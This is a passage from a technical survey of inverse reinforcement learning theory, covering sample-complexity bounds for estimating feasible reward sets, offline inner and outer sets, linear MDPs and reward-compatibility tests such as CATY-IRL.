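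The same reasoning applies to worst-case planning. If the Hausdorff distance is at most ε, a policy's largest regret over the estimated set is within 2Hε of its largest regret over the true set. For ε = 0.1 and H = 12 steps, the two can differ by up to 2.4, on a scale where returns range from −12 to 12. Reducing that bound to 0.1 would require a reward error 24 times smaller and therefore about 576 times as many samples.

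The Hausdorff distance between reward sets is the right measure for worst-case transfer because it covers every feasible reward and counts errors in every state, including states that matter only in the target environment.

Earlier work asked for less. The 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues, which Lazzati and colleagues credit with the first analysis of how many samples it takes to estimate the feasible set, assumes that the learner knows the target environment. It fixes one reward in the true set, such as the expert's own, and one in the estimated set, such as the one that an IRL algorithm selects. Each must have a counterpart in the other set with nearly the same optimal Q function in the target. Up to logarithmic factors, uniform sampling then needs at most about

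SA / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²)

samples, where γ and γ′ are the discount factors in the source and the target and rewards are at most 1 in size. The extra factor of S is gone because only one V matters at a time.

However, this guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for each pair of rewards separately. A worst-case planner searches the whole estimated set for the most damaging reward and may well find one for which the estimate is wrong, so it needs a guarantee that holds for all rewards at once.

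The 2021 paper also shows more precisely which errors matter. An error in the reward for a state and action affects the target in proportion to how often the agent visits that pair under the best policy for either the true reward or the estimated one, so a large error in a pair that neither policy visits has no effect on the target. If the resulting error in the optimal Q function is ε, the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ′), or 20ε when γ′ = 0.9.

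These transfer results make the strong assumption that every reward feasible in the source also makes the expert's behaviour in the target optimal. The running example violates this assumption, because the best action in the target is x under one feasible reward and z under another. Metelli and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, and to avoid it they suggest observing the expert in several environments or assuming a noisy expert. Their analysis therefore covers errors from limited data but not the ambiguity that more data cannot remove.

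### Choosing where to sample

Some errors matter more than others, so a learner can save samples by choosing its queries. The 2021 paper does this with the TRAVEL algorithm. In each round, an IRL algorithm selects a reward from the current estimated set. TRAVEL then finds the policies that are close to optimal for that reward in the target and distributes the next batch of queries to reduce the errors that could affect those policies most. Actions that are clearly bad in the target receive fewer samples.

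Metelli and colleagues tested TRAVEL against uniform sampling on a chain of six states with ten actions. Uniform sampling seemed better at first, but TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half as many samples.

Another experiment compared TRAVEL with copying the expert on a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the centre. In the source environment, the obstacle pushed the agent back 80% of the time, so the expert walked around it. Copying worked well when the target environment was identical but got worse as the obstacle became easier to pass. TRAVEL led to an optimal policy in all four target environments when combined with a rule that picks the reward with the widest margin between the expert's action and the alternatives.

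On 200 randomly generated environments, three standard rules for selecting a feasible reward led to good policies faster than picking one at random, and with random selection it was hard to bring the error close to zero. All these experiments used rewards that depend on the state alone, and they measured the performance of a single selected reward, not how accurately TRAVEL estimates the whole set.

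### Exploring without a simulator

With a forward model, no method can guarantee a small reward error everywhere, because some states may be almost impossible to reach. The error measure has to give such states less weight.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the setting with an agent standing where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. An expert may recommend the path to a carrot even though it would prefer the treasure on another path, because the treasure is very hard to reach. To interpret the advice, the agent has to learn how passable each path is, which it can do only by walking them.

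The AceIRL algorithm tracks how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and step. This uncertainty shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. A simple greedy version treats the uncertainty as a reward and follows the policy that would collect the most of it, which takes the agent to the places where the reward is most uncertain. The full version chooses the policy whose next batch of runs should reduce the uncertainty the most, and it concentrates on behaviour that could still be optimal.

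Ignoring logarithmic factors, both versions need at most about H⁵SA/ε² samples, the same bound that Lindner and colleagues obtain for uniform sampling with a simulator. The bound has H⁵ rather than H³ because ε here is an error in the return. Converting a reward error into a return error multiplies it by 2H, and since the number of samples grows with 1/ε², this contributes the extra factor of H².

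Having a simulator was still a clear advantage in the experiments. The table shows how many samples each method needed to bring regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best policy and 1 is the worst. The figures are averages over 50 runs, and the methods without a simulator explored in batches of 50 episodes.

| Method | Access to the environment | Four paths | Double chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Generative model | 1,900 | 1,980 |
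| Random exploration | Forward model | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| AceIRL, greedy | Forward model | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| AceIRL, full | Forward model | 10,780 | 11,580 |

The full version of AceIRL needed 40 to 50% fewer samples than random exploration but almost six times as many as uniform sampling with a simulator. With batches of 200 episodes, its total for the four paths rose to 16,160 samples, only slightly fewer than random exploration needed. In the small gridworld and random environments from the 2021 paper, random exploration did about as well as AceIRL.

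AceIRL's guarantee covers only returns measured from the start of a run in the source environment, which limits its use for transfer. Suppose that no policy in the source visits a certain state more than once in 1,000 runs on average. A reward error of 1 in that state changes returns in the source by at most 0.001, so AceIRL may leave it uncorrected. In a target environment where every run passes through that state, the same error can change returns by 1.

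It is also doubtful whether the guarantee covers all feasible rewards at once. Lindner and colleagues state it for every reward in both sets, but Metelli and colleagues (2023) group it with guarantees for one chosen pair. The statistical bound in the analysis suits a single fixed V, and the result lacks the extra factor of S that covering every V would normally require.

| Result | Access | What has to be accurate | Rewards covered | Sufficient samples, up to logarithmic factors |
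|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Generative model | Optimal Q function in a known target | One chosen from each set | SA/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²) |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2022 | Forward model | Return from the start of the source | All as stated, one from each set on the stricter reading | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Generative model | Reward for every state, action and step | All | (H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S) |

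### Estimating one reward with the target in view

Hao and colleagues also use the target environment during estimation, but they work with fixed datasets from both environments and estimate a single reward. They assume a maximum causal entropy expert, whose choice frequencies determine the reward up to shaping. A convention, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state, then singles out one reward.

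The word "minimax" in the paper's title refers to the estimation method, not to a worst case over rewards. In both environments, the correct value function satisfies a Bellman equation, which links each action's value to its reward and the next state's value. The estimator minimises over candidate value functions and maximises over test functions, which show where a candidate violates the equation. The estimator estimates the reward that the convention fixes, and the resulting policy has no protection against the other rewards in the feasible set.

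Hao and colleagues estimate the reward from the source data and plan in the target at the same time, by solving the source and target equations together. If the reward were estimated first and then treated as exact, any error left over from solving the source equation would carry into the target's rewards. Solving the equations together has the same effect as adding a correction to the target equation that offsets this error, so small errors of this kind cancel to a first approximation. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment remain, and the joint problem is larger, so the method need not be better on every dataset.

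They tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest of three noise levels for the target policy, the mean squared error of the estimated state values fell from 83.4 with the two-stage approach to 6.7 with the joint one. The policies improved only slightly, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168, and by about 4% and 1% at the other two noise levels. The bound on regret shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many from both environments.

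## What can a fixed dataset reveal about the set?

In many applications, the learner has only a log of past behaviour and cannot query a simulator or run new experiments. Researchers call this the offline setting. More logged data reduces the error for actions that appear in the log but gives no information about actions that don't. The missing actions matter because a reward is feasible only if no alternative would have earned the expert more, and what an alternative earns depends on the states it leads to.

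In their 2024 paper on this setting, Lazzati and colleagues assume two datasets. One contains runs of an expert who never randomises, and it shows what the expert does. The other shows where actions lead, using runs of a behaviour policy that explores more widely. They also assume that in every state the expert visits, the behaviour policy takes the expert's action at least occasionally.

### Why logged data cannot identify the set

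No method can learn the feasible set from a fixed dataset if the behaviour policy leaves some state-action pairs unvisited. The proof compares two environments that differ only in where one unlogged action leads. Their feasible sets differ by some fixed distance, but both environments produce any given log with the same probability, so a method's estimates have the same distribution in both. A method that works would have to produce an estimate close to the true feasible set with probability above ½ in each environment. No estimate can be close to both sets, so the two probabilities cannot both exceed ½.

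The argument holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly. The newer definition of the set requires the expert to be optimal only from the start, so missing data about states that no policy can reach does not matter.

### Inner and outer sets

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that can be identified from the data. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible wherever the unlogged actions lead. The outer set contains the rewards that are feasible for at least one place those actions could lead. The true feasible set contains the inner set and is contained in the outer one. These are the tightest learnable bounds, and all three sets coincide if the log covers everything.

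Suppose the learner in the running example does not know what the expert's three options do. In the log, the expert always took option 1, which delivered A, and other people sometimes took option 2, which delivered B. Nobody took option 3, so as far as the learner knows, it could deliver A, B, C or any lottery over them.

The expert's choice implies a ≥ b whatever option 3 delivers. If option 3 delivers C, the choice also implies a ≥ c, and no other outcome would restrict the rewards more. The inner set is therefore the familiar pyramid, which fills a third of the cube of possible rewards. But if option 3 delivers A, rejecting it reveals nothing about c, so the outer set contains every reward with a ≥ b, which is half of the cube.

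If option 3 really delivers C, the true set equals the inner set, although the learner cannot know this. If it delivers B or C with equal chance, the true conditions are a ≥ b and a ≥ (b + c)/2. The true set fills 5/12 of the cube, midway between the inner set's 4/12 and the outer set's 6/12.

Without the log of option 2, the inner set would still be the pyramid, but the outer set would be the whole cube. All three options might deliver A, in which case the expert's choice would not rule out any reward.

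Expert data alone also limit the inner set to rewards that give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state, as Lazzati and colleagues show. Consider a driver who pays a toll to get to work sooner. As far as the learner knows, the free road might be just as fast, so the inner set excludes every reward that counts the toll as a cost. The remaining rewards are close to a reward for copying the expert. Data showing that the free road leads somewhere different from the toll road would bring the excluded rewards back.

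The older definition of feasibility, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state, would make the inner set nearly useless. If the log missed at least one state at every step, then within each step after the first, the expert's actions would all have to earn the same reward, and no other action could earn more.

### Keeping the true set between the estimates

So far, the learner knew exactly where the logged actions lead, but with limited data it has to estimate this. IRLO, the simpler of the two algorithms by Lazzati and colleagues, computes the inner and outer sets as if its estimates were exact, so its outer set can exclude feasible rewards. In the earlier example, option 2 delivers C 10% of the time but all ten logged attempts delivered B, so IRLO wrongly excludes the reward (0.9, 1, 0).

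IRLO lacks inclusion monotonicity. A method has this property if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimated inner set lies inside the true feasible set and its estimated outer set contains the true feasible set. An empty inner set and an outer set of all rewards would meet this requirement trivially, so Lazzati and colleagues combine it with a PAC guarantee.

The second algorithm, PIRLO, considers all transition probabilities that are statistically compatible with the log. Its inner set includes only rewards that are feasible under all of them, and its outer set keeps every reward that is feasible under at least one. In the example, if the chance of C were 26%, ten Bs in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. If that chance counts as compatible with the log, option 2 may return only 0.74 under the reward (0.9, 1, 0), compared with 0.9 for option 1, so the reward stays in the outer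 set.

Checking this condition exactly is hard because the same probabilities affect both the expert's return and the alternative's. PIRLO lets each return use different probabilities. For the inner set, it compares the lowest plausible return of the expert's action with the highest plausible return of the alternative. For the outer set, it does the reverse. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger than necessary, so inclusion still holds. Each test takes on the order of HS²A log S operations. PIRLO classifies a candidate reward as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly infeasible, or undecided. It can also check a reward that another IRL algorithm has selected.

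### What coverage costs

Lazzati and colleagues mainly measure accuracy by weighting the reward error for each logged action by how often the behaviour policy takes it. They also divide the error by the size of the larger reward, so this measure works without a bound on rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, IRLO then needs at most about

(H³Z log(1/δ)/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S_max) + log(1/δ)/ρ

runs of the behaviour policy. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the policy can reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any single step. ρ is the probability that a run includes the rarest of the Z combinations.

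The last term is the number of runs needed to see that rarest combination at least once, about 300 for ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The required size of the expert's dataset has only a term of this kind, whatever the value of ε, because the expert never randomises and so a single observation per state and step reveals its action.

PIRLO needs an additional

(H⁶ log(1/δ)/(ρ_E ε²)) × (log(1/δ) + S_max)

runs, where ρ_E is the probability that a run of the behaviour policy includes the rarest combination that the expert uses. For a task with 12 steps, H⁶ is 1,728 times H³. The cost is especially high if the behaviour policy rarely follows the expert to the end of a long task.

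Planning in a new environment also requires accurate rewards for combinations that are rare in the source but may be common in the target. If the error must be small for every combination, H⁴/ρ replaces H³Z in the first term. The learner can avoid very small values of ρ by treating the rarest combinations as unlogged. It then needs fewer runs, but the inner set shrinks and the outer set grows. Lazzati and colleagues had no lower bound for this problem in 2024, so it was unclear how many of the runs were unavoidable.

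### Lowering uncertain rewards

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai apply caution differently, by lowering individual rewards. For each pair of true and estimated rewards with the same V and A, they compute how much a chosen evaluation policy's value differs between the two rewards, averaged over the states the policy visits. The error is the largest such difference over all steps and all pairs.

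This measure is never smaller than a Hausdorff distance based on the same comparison, because the Hausdorff distance matches each reward with its nearest counterpart. A version that covers all evaluation policies also detects errors that the measure used by Lindner and colleagues misses. Zhao, Wang and Bai construct problems that are 0 apart under Lindner and colleagues' measure but 1 apart under the all-policy version.

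The offline algorithm RLP uses runs of a behaviour policy in which each visited state comes with an action from the expert. It also works with a yes-or-no label for whether the expert might take the logged action. RLP puts the estimated transition probabilities into the explicit formula and subtracts an amount for uncertainty. For an action that appears n times in the log, this amount shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With high probability, no estimated reward then exceeds its true counterpart for any state, action or step.

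Suppose a planner finds the best policy under one of these estimates. That policy's true return is at least as high as its estimated return, which is at least as high as the estimated return of the truly best policy. If the log covers the truly best policy well, that policy's estimated return is at most ε below its true return, so the planner's policy has a true return within ε of the best. Without the subtraction, an action with little data could look better than it is, and the planner could choose it.

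For small ε, RLP needs about H⁴Sκ log N/ε² runs. The coverage factor κ compares how often the evaluation policy and the behaviour policy visit each state-action pair. It is at most 1 if both are the same deterministic policy, and infinite if the evaluation policy visits a pair that the behaviour policy never does. The term log N reflects how many clearly different value functions the learner has to consider. For the full set, log N is at most about S, which gives about H⁴S²κ/ε² runs.

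Zhao, Wang and Bai also prove that any method needs at least about H²Sκ·min(S, A)/ε² runs in the worst case. Ignoring logarithms and powers of H, RLP is therefore optimal when there are no more states than actions. Most tasks have many more states than actions, and for them the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of S/A.

The paper's online algorithm, RLE, first explores to find a behaviour policy with broad coverage, then applies RLP to the data it collects. The resulting estimate is accurate for all evaluation policies at once. RLE needs about H⁴S²A/ε² runs to estimate the full set, and the lower bound is H³SA·min(S, A)/ε². However, the theorem applies only if ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for 10 states, 4 actions and 12 steps. The paper concludes that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning, judged by how fast the number of runs grows.

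The same approach extends to a target environment with the same states and actions, provided the policy of interest visits no state-action pair in the target more than κ′ times as often as the behaviour policy visits it in the source. RLP then needs about H⁴SAκ′ log N/ε² runs. Unlike the 2021 transfer analysis by Metelli and colleagues, this does not require the expert's behaviour in the target to be optimal under every feasible reward. In the running example, though, no finite κ′ works for action z, because z always leads to C and no logged run reached C.

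Even with good coverage, the guarantee applies to each pair of rewards separately. The estimate built from the V and A of the expert's reward is a good substitute for that reward. Because the learner does not know this V and A, it still needs a rule for choosing a policy when many rewards are possible.

### A linear program for expert data

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires only logged runs of the expert. It uses the same linear program as the 2026 paper on normal cones, but replaces the expert's occupancy measure and the dynamics with estimates from the log. The estimated flows between states do not balance exactly, so the program allows some imbalance. It also allows the expert to be slightly suboptimal. Multiplying each reward by the expert's estimated occupancy keeps all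 the constraints linear. State-action pairs that are not in the log get a reward of zero.

The resulting set is a polyhedron, a convex region with flat faces, so it is easy to optimise over. For instance, a learner with a few runs of a random policy can select the reward that maximises the gap between the expert and that policy. Kim and colleagues contrast this with RLP, whose uncertainty term makes the estimated set non-convex.

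By their theorem, the expert does nearly as well under every reward in the polyhedron as any policy whose occupancy is at most B times the expert's. The error scales with √(SA/N), where N is now the number of runs. But the proof relies on the ratio of each policy's occupancy to the expert's, which leaves out every state-action pair the expert never visits, so the guarantee holds only for policies that use only the pairs the expert visits. If the expert never randomises, the only such policy is the expert's own.

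In the running example, with perfect data and no tolerance, a reward of −1 for A and 0 for B and C satisfies all the constraints, even though the expert always chooses A and would have done better with B or C.

The experiments do not test this weakness. Kim and colleagues used random environments with 10 states and two actions, where one action always earned a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9. Over 200 trials for each sample size, the linear program generally came closer to optimal behaviour than a maximum-likelihood method. But because the same action was best in every state, a reward that simply favoured logged actions would have solved the task. The theorem's error bound is also uninformative here, because cutting the runs off after 20 steps adds at least 0.72 to it, while the returns of any two policies differ by at most 0.1 on the same scale.

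### Which set a worst-case planner needs

The methods differ in where the expert's reward lies relative to the set they return:

| Method | Data | What it returns | Where the expert's reward lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRLO | Runs of the expert and of a behaviour policy | Estimated inner and outer sets | Close to the outer set, given enough data |
| PIRLO | The same | Inner and outer sets that respect inclusion | In the outer set, with probability at least 1 − δ |
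| RLP | Runs of a behaviour policy with expert actions or labels | A lowered estimate of each feasible reward | At or above one of the estimates, if the expert would act optimally in every state |
| Linear program of 2024 | Runs of the expert | A polyhedron, with zero reward for unlogged pairs | Possibly outside the polyhedron |

A worst-case guarantee covers the expert only if the set contains the expert's reward, so the planner needs the outer set, with inclusion. Suppose that option 3 actually delivers B or C with equal chance, and that the planner plays x in the target environment, which gives A or B with equal chance. Over the inner set, the largest regret of x is 0.5, under the reward (1, 0, 1). But the reward (0.5, 0, 1) is also feasible, and under it x returns 0.25 while z returns 1, for a regret of 0.75. The inner set therefore understates the worst-case regret. Over the outer set,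 the largest regret of x is 1, under (0, 0, 1). This bound holds, but it is more cautious than the true set requires. The inner set is still useful for comparison, because the gap between 0.5 and 1 shows how much the missing data could matter.

The linear program of 2024 gives even less protection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its set contains only rewards of the form (a, 0, 0), under which x is always the best action. A planner using this set would calculate zero regret, but under the reward (1, 0, 0.8) its regret is 0.3.

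RLP's estimates are safe for a planner that maximises its lowest return. If no estimated reward exceeds its true counterpart, no policy's estimated return exceeds its true return, in the source or in the target. Regret is harder to bound, because the estimates may also underestimate the return of the best alternative policy. A regret bound holds, up to ε, only if the log covers the best target policy for every reward in the set.

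A planner using the outer set has to bound the rewards, because Lazzati and colleagues allow them to be any size. Applying the same bound to all the sets keeps them nested. The outer set also may not be convex, because it is a union of feasible sets, one for each possibility. A lack of convexity does not change a policy's worst case, because adding averages of the rewards to the set neither lowers the policy's lowest return nor raises its largest regret. But it makes the worst reward harder to find, and PIRLO's test checks only one candidate at a time.

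## Can the approach work when there are too many states to list?

The bounds in the last two sections on the data needed to estimate the feasible set all grow with the number of states. This rules out tasks such as driving, where the positions and speeds of nearby cars combine in more ways than a computer could list. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem, and known lower bounds show that no algorithm can solve it unless the states share some structure. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that one simple kind of structure is enough for ordinary reinforcement learning. An environment with this structure is called a linear Markov decision process, and it is usually among the first settings where theorists test whether a method scales.

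### Linear Markov decision processes

In a linear Markov decision process, a known feature map φ describes each state-action pair by a list of d numbers. Rewards and transition probabilities are both weighted sums of these features:

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h and p_h(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The learner knows neither the reward weights θ_h nor the transition weights μ_h(s′).

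In the simplest case, each action is a mixture of d lotteries over next states, and its features are the probabilities of each lottery. In the running example's target environment, the three lotteries lead with certainty to A, B and C respectively, action x has the features (½, ½, 0), and the reward weights are (a, b, c). Even if there were a million states, each with its own mixtures of A, B and C, the reward would still have only three unknown numbers.

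The Q function of every policy is then also linear in the features, because the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state are both weighted sums of the same features. So a learner can estimate d weights per step instead of a value for every state, and what it learns in one state carries over to others. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm whose total loss while learning does not depend on the number of states.

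Every tabular problem, which has a separate entry for each state and action, is also a linear problem with SA features, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Many broader models include the linear model as a special case, so a method that fails in the linear model also fails in those. Success in the linear model is only a first step, because few real tasks satisfy its assumption exactly.

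### A single unseen state can change the set

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that linear structure is not enough for estimating the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility*, the 2025 extension by Lazzati and colleagues, gives a short proof using a one-step task that starts in a random state and offers the same two actions everywhere. Each action has a single feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The first action therefore earns the same unknown amount θ, between −1 and 1, in every state, and the second earns nothing.

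If the expert takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in even one state, the two actions must be equally good, so θ = 0. Seeing the first action in 999,999 of a million states therefore doesn't settle whether the feasible set is [0, 1] or {0}, and the Hausdorff distance between these sets is 1. In the worst case, the learner must query the expert in every state.

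The difficulty is that linear structure restricts the rewards and dynamics but not the expert's policy. If the learner already knows that policy, the number of exploration runs it needs depends on d, not on the number of states.

Assuming that nearby states have similar features is not enough, because the expert could still act differently in them. Lazzati and colleagues also consider a stronger assumption, that the features of the expert's chosen action change gradually from state to state. Observing the expert at a grid of points is then enough, provided that the grid is fine enough to distinguish different actions. If that requires a spacing of 0.1 and each state consists of six numbers between 0 and 1, the grid has a million points.

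The set is also hard to write down. It contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them. In small tasks, a manageable number of inequalities describes the set completely, but a task with a million states and four actions would need four million for each step.

### Measuring how well a reward fits

The million-state example also shows how strict the feasible set is. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, the set excludes θ = 1, although under that reward the expert loses only a millionth on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of fit, called reward compatibility. Let J*(r) be the best return achievable under a reward r, and J^E(r) the expert's return under it. The measure is the expert's shortfall:

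J*(r) − J^E(r)

The shortfall is zero for every feasible reward, and a larger shortfall means a worse fit. In their example, an expert picks a muffin over a cake and a soup. The last two columns of the table show what a planner would choose if it adopted each reward and its regret under the expert's own reward.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall | Planner's choice | Planner's regret |
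|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | Muffin | 0 |
| Nearly compatible | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | Cake | 0.01 |
| Preferences reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Soup | 2 |
| Wrong about cake and soup | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | Soup | 2 |

The feasible set excludes the last three rewards without distinguishing among them. The shortfall separates the second from the third but scores the second and fourth the same, even though the fourth leads the planner to choose the soup that the expert hates. The expert's choice shows how the muffin compares with the best option, but not how the cake compares with the soup.

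A small shortfall therefore does not make a reward safe to plan with, and neither does feasibility. Requiring the muffin to be the only best choice does not help much either. If the reward is 1 for the muffin and 0.99 for the soup, a planner that settles for a nearly optimal choice could still pick the soup. According to the 2025 paper by Lazzati and colleagues, a reward is safe to plan with in the source environment if every nearly optimal policy under it visits almost the same states and actions as the expert.

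Accepting every reward with a shortfall of at most Δ enlarges the feasible set. In the running example, the conditions become b ≤ a + Δ and c ≤ a + Δ, the same as for an expert who may be slightly suboptimal. Here, though, Δ can be an allowance for estimation error even if the expert is optimal.

Like the tolerance t for a suboptimal expert, the threshold Δ is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. Dividing the reward (0.9, 1, 0) by ten reduces the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01. The ratio J^E(r)/J*(r) stays at 0.9, but adding 1 to every entry of the original reward raises it to 0.95. Lazzati and colleagues show that no measure based on the two returns can stay the same under both kinds of change, rescaling and adding a constant, and still indicate how far the expert falls short. They choose the difference, partly because most reinforcement learning theory uses it.

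### Testing one reward at a time

The CATY-IRL algorithm checks whether a candidate reward's shortfall is at most a chosen threshold, using a dataset of demonstrations and a forward model of the environment.

The algorithm begins with reward-free exploration, which collects runs that cover the environment well enough to plan for any reward chosen later. This stage does not use the demonstrations. Afterward, the algorithm can test any number of candidate rewards without collecting more runs.

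To test a candidate reward r, CATY-IRL first estimates J^E(r) by adding up the candidate's rewards along each demonstration and averaging the totals. If rewards are linear, it can average the expert's features once and then compute this estimate for each new candidate as a weighted sum of those averages. Next, it estimates J*(r) by using the exploration data to plan for the candidate. It then subtracts the first estimate from the second and compares the result with the threshold.

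In the running example, the candidate (0.9, 1, 0) gives the expert a return of 0.9, while the best return is 1. The candidate passes at a threshold of 0.15 and fails at 0.05.

A rarely visited state has little effect on an average, so this test does not require knowing what the expert does in every state. Leaving out one state in the million-state example changes the expert's average return by at most a millionth.

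Under the PAC guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated shortfall is within ε of the true one for all candidates at once. Only candidates whose shortfall is within ε of the threshold can then be misclassified. A worst-case planner should set the threshold to ε to avoid excluding the expert's reward. This keeps the whole feasible set and admits other rewards only if their shortfall is at most 2ε.

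### How much data the test needs

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the following numbers of runs are sufficient:

| Task | Candidates | Demonstrations | Exploration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | A small number k | H² log(k/δ)/ε² | H³SAk log(k/δ)/ε² |
| Tabular | All rewards | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear | All linear rewards | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

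Testing a few candidate rewards takes far fewer demonstrations than testing all of them. Suppose a task has 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Using the constants from the proof, about 5,000 demonstrations are enough to test one candidate, 13,000 to test a thousand, and 390,000 to test every possible reward.

The main result is that the number of states does not appear in the linear row. The formula for exploration leaves out a term of order H⁶d^4.5/ε, which matters less as ε shrinks. With 20 features and 12 steps, and ignoring logarithms, this term is larger than the one shown unless ε is below about 0.00005. The bound shows that a large state space is not an obstacle in itself, but the method may still need a lot of exploration.

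For tabular tasks, Lazzati and colleagues also prove lower bounds on exploration. In the worst case, any method needs about H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² runs to test even one reward, and about H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² to be prepared to test every reward. CATY-IRL matches both rates up to logarithmic factors. The second formula is the same as the one for estimating the whole feasible set with a generative model, although here it counts whole runs and the error is measured in returns instead of rewards. In tabular tasks, preparing to test every reward is therefore not clearly easier than estimating the set.

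No one has proved a lower bound for linear tasks, but the 2024 paper conjectures that the factor d² is unavoidable even for a single reward. Neither that paper nor its 2025 extension tests the algorithm in experiments.

### Suboptimal experts and fixed datasets

The 2025 extension adapts the test to an expert whose shortfall lies between known limits L and U. The measure of fit is the distance from the shortfall under a given reward to that interval. For an expert who chooses A, the reward (0.5, 0.6, 0) gives a shortfall of 0.1. If the limits are 0.3 and 0.5, this shortfall is 0.2 from the interval. CATY-IRL needs the same amount of data as before, because it estimates the same two returns.

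Lazzati and colleagues also extend the negative result about the feasible set to suboptimal experts, but it matters less in practice there. Suppose the expert in the million-state example may fall short of optimal by up to 0.1. If the expert always takes the first action, θ can range from −0.1 to 1. If it deviates in one state, θ can range from −0.1000001 to 1. The learner needs to observe the last state only if this difference matters. Allowing the expert to be slightly suboptimal removes the instability in this example, much as a positive threshold does in the compatibility test.

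A fixed dataset may not show where some actions lead, so the learner cannot determine the best achievable return. The extension therefore computes the shortfall twice, once with the unlogged transitions that make the reward fit best and once with those that make it fit worst. The CATY-OFF-IRL algorithm finds both values by planning backwards from the last step. It assumes that each unlogged action leads to the least valuable next state for the best fit and to the most valuable next state for the worst fit.

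In the earlier log, option 1 delivered A, option 2 delivered B, and nobody tried option 3. Under the reward (0.5, 0, 1), the expert earns 0.5. The shortfall is 0 if option 3 delivers B and 0.5 if it delivers C, so the reward belongs to the outer set but not the inner one. More generally, the outer set contains the rewards whose best-case shortfall is zero, and the inner set contains those whose worst-case shortfall is zero.

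A positive threshold also makes the inner set less restrictive when the log contains only expert data. For the driver who pays a toll to save time, a reward that counts a toll of 0.1 as a cost has a worst-case shortfall of 0.1. The inner set therefore excludes this reward at a threshold of zero but includes it at 0.1.

Testing all rewards in this way takes about H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²ρ) runs of the behaviour policy, where ρ is the probability that a run includes the rarest combination of state, action and step that this policy can reach. Unlike IRLO and PIRLO, the method does not require the behaviour policy to cover the expert's actions. But it works only for tabular tasks, since it relies on a list of the combinations in the log. Also, ρ can be tiny when there are many states. Kim and colleagues (2026) offer an offline algorithm with function approximation, and tested it on a gridworld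 and on fine-tuning a language model.

### What a worst-case planner can do with the test

A planner can use the test directly if it has a short list of candidate rewards. Suppose the list in the running example contains (1, 0.6, 0.2), (1, 0, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). The expert's shortfall is 0 under the first two and 0.7 under the third, so a threshold of 0.1 eliminates only the third. Over the remaining two, the largest regret of action x in the target environment is 0.3. This bound is guaranteed only if the expert's reward is on the list. Over the whole feasible set, the largest regret of x is 0.5, which occurs under (1, 0, 1).

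When the states can't be listed, the planner has to search for the most damaging reward consistent with the demonstrations, and a yes-or-no check of whether each reward fits gives little guidance on where to search. Suppose the expert makes 20 separate choices, each among three outcomes with their own rewards. A random reward fits all 20 choices about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

If a reward fails the test, the planning step has found a policy that beats the expert by more than Δ under that reward. No policy can do this under an acceptable reward, so limiting this policy's advantage to Δ gives a linear inequality that every acceptable reward satisfies and the rejected one violates. In the running example, rejecting (0.9, 1, 0) at Δ = 0.05 means that b must be at most a + 0.05, which also eliminates many other rewards. A procedure that returns such inequalities is called a separation oracle,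 and it makes the search much more efficient. In a linear task, the inequality involves only d weights per step, however many states there are.

In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli use this extra information to estimate how much more one given policy returns than another under the unknown reward. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds the smallest and largest differences possible under the acceptable rewards and outputs the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. To find these two values, it treats the shortfall as a constraint and adjusts the reward step by step, using the slope of the constraint to stay close to the acceptable set.

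They illustrated this on a simulated road with 12 states, where the reward had three unknown numbers and the learner had six pieces of feedback, including one demonstration policy. The feedback was consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

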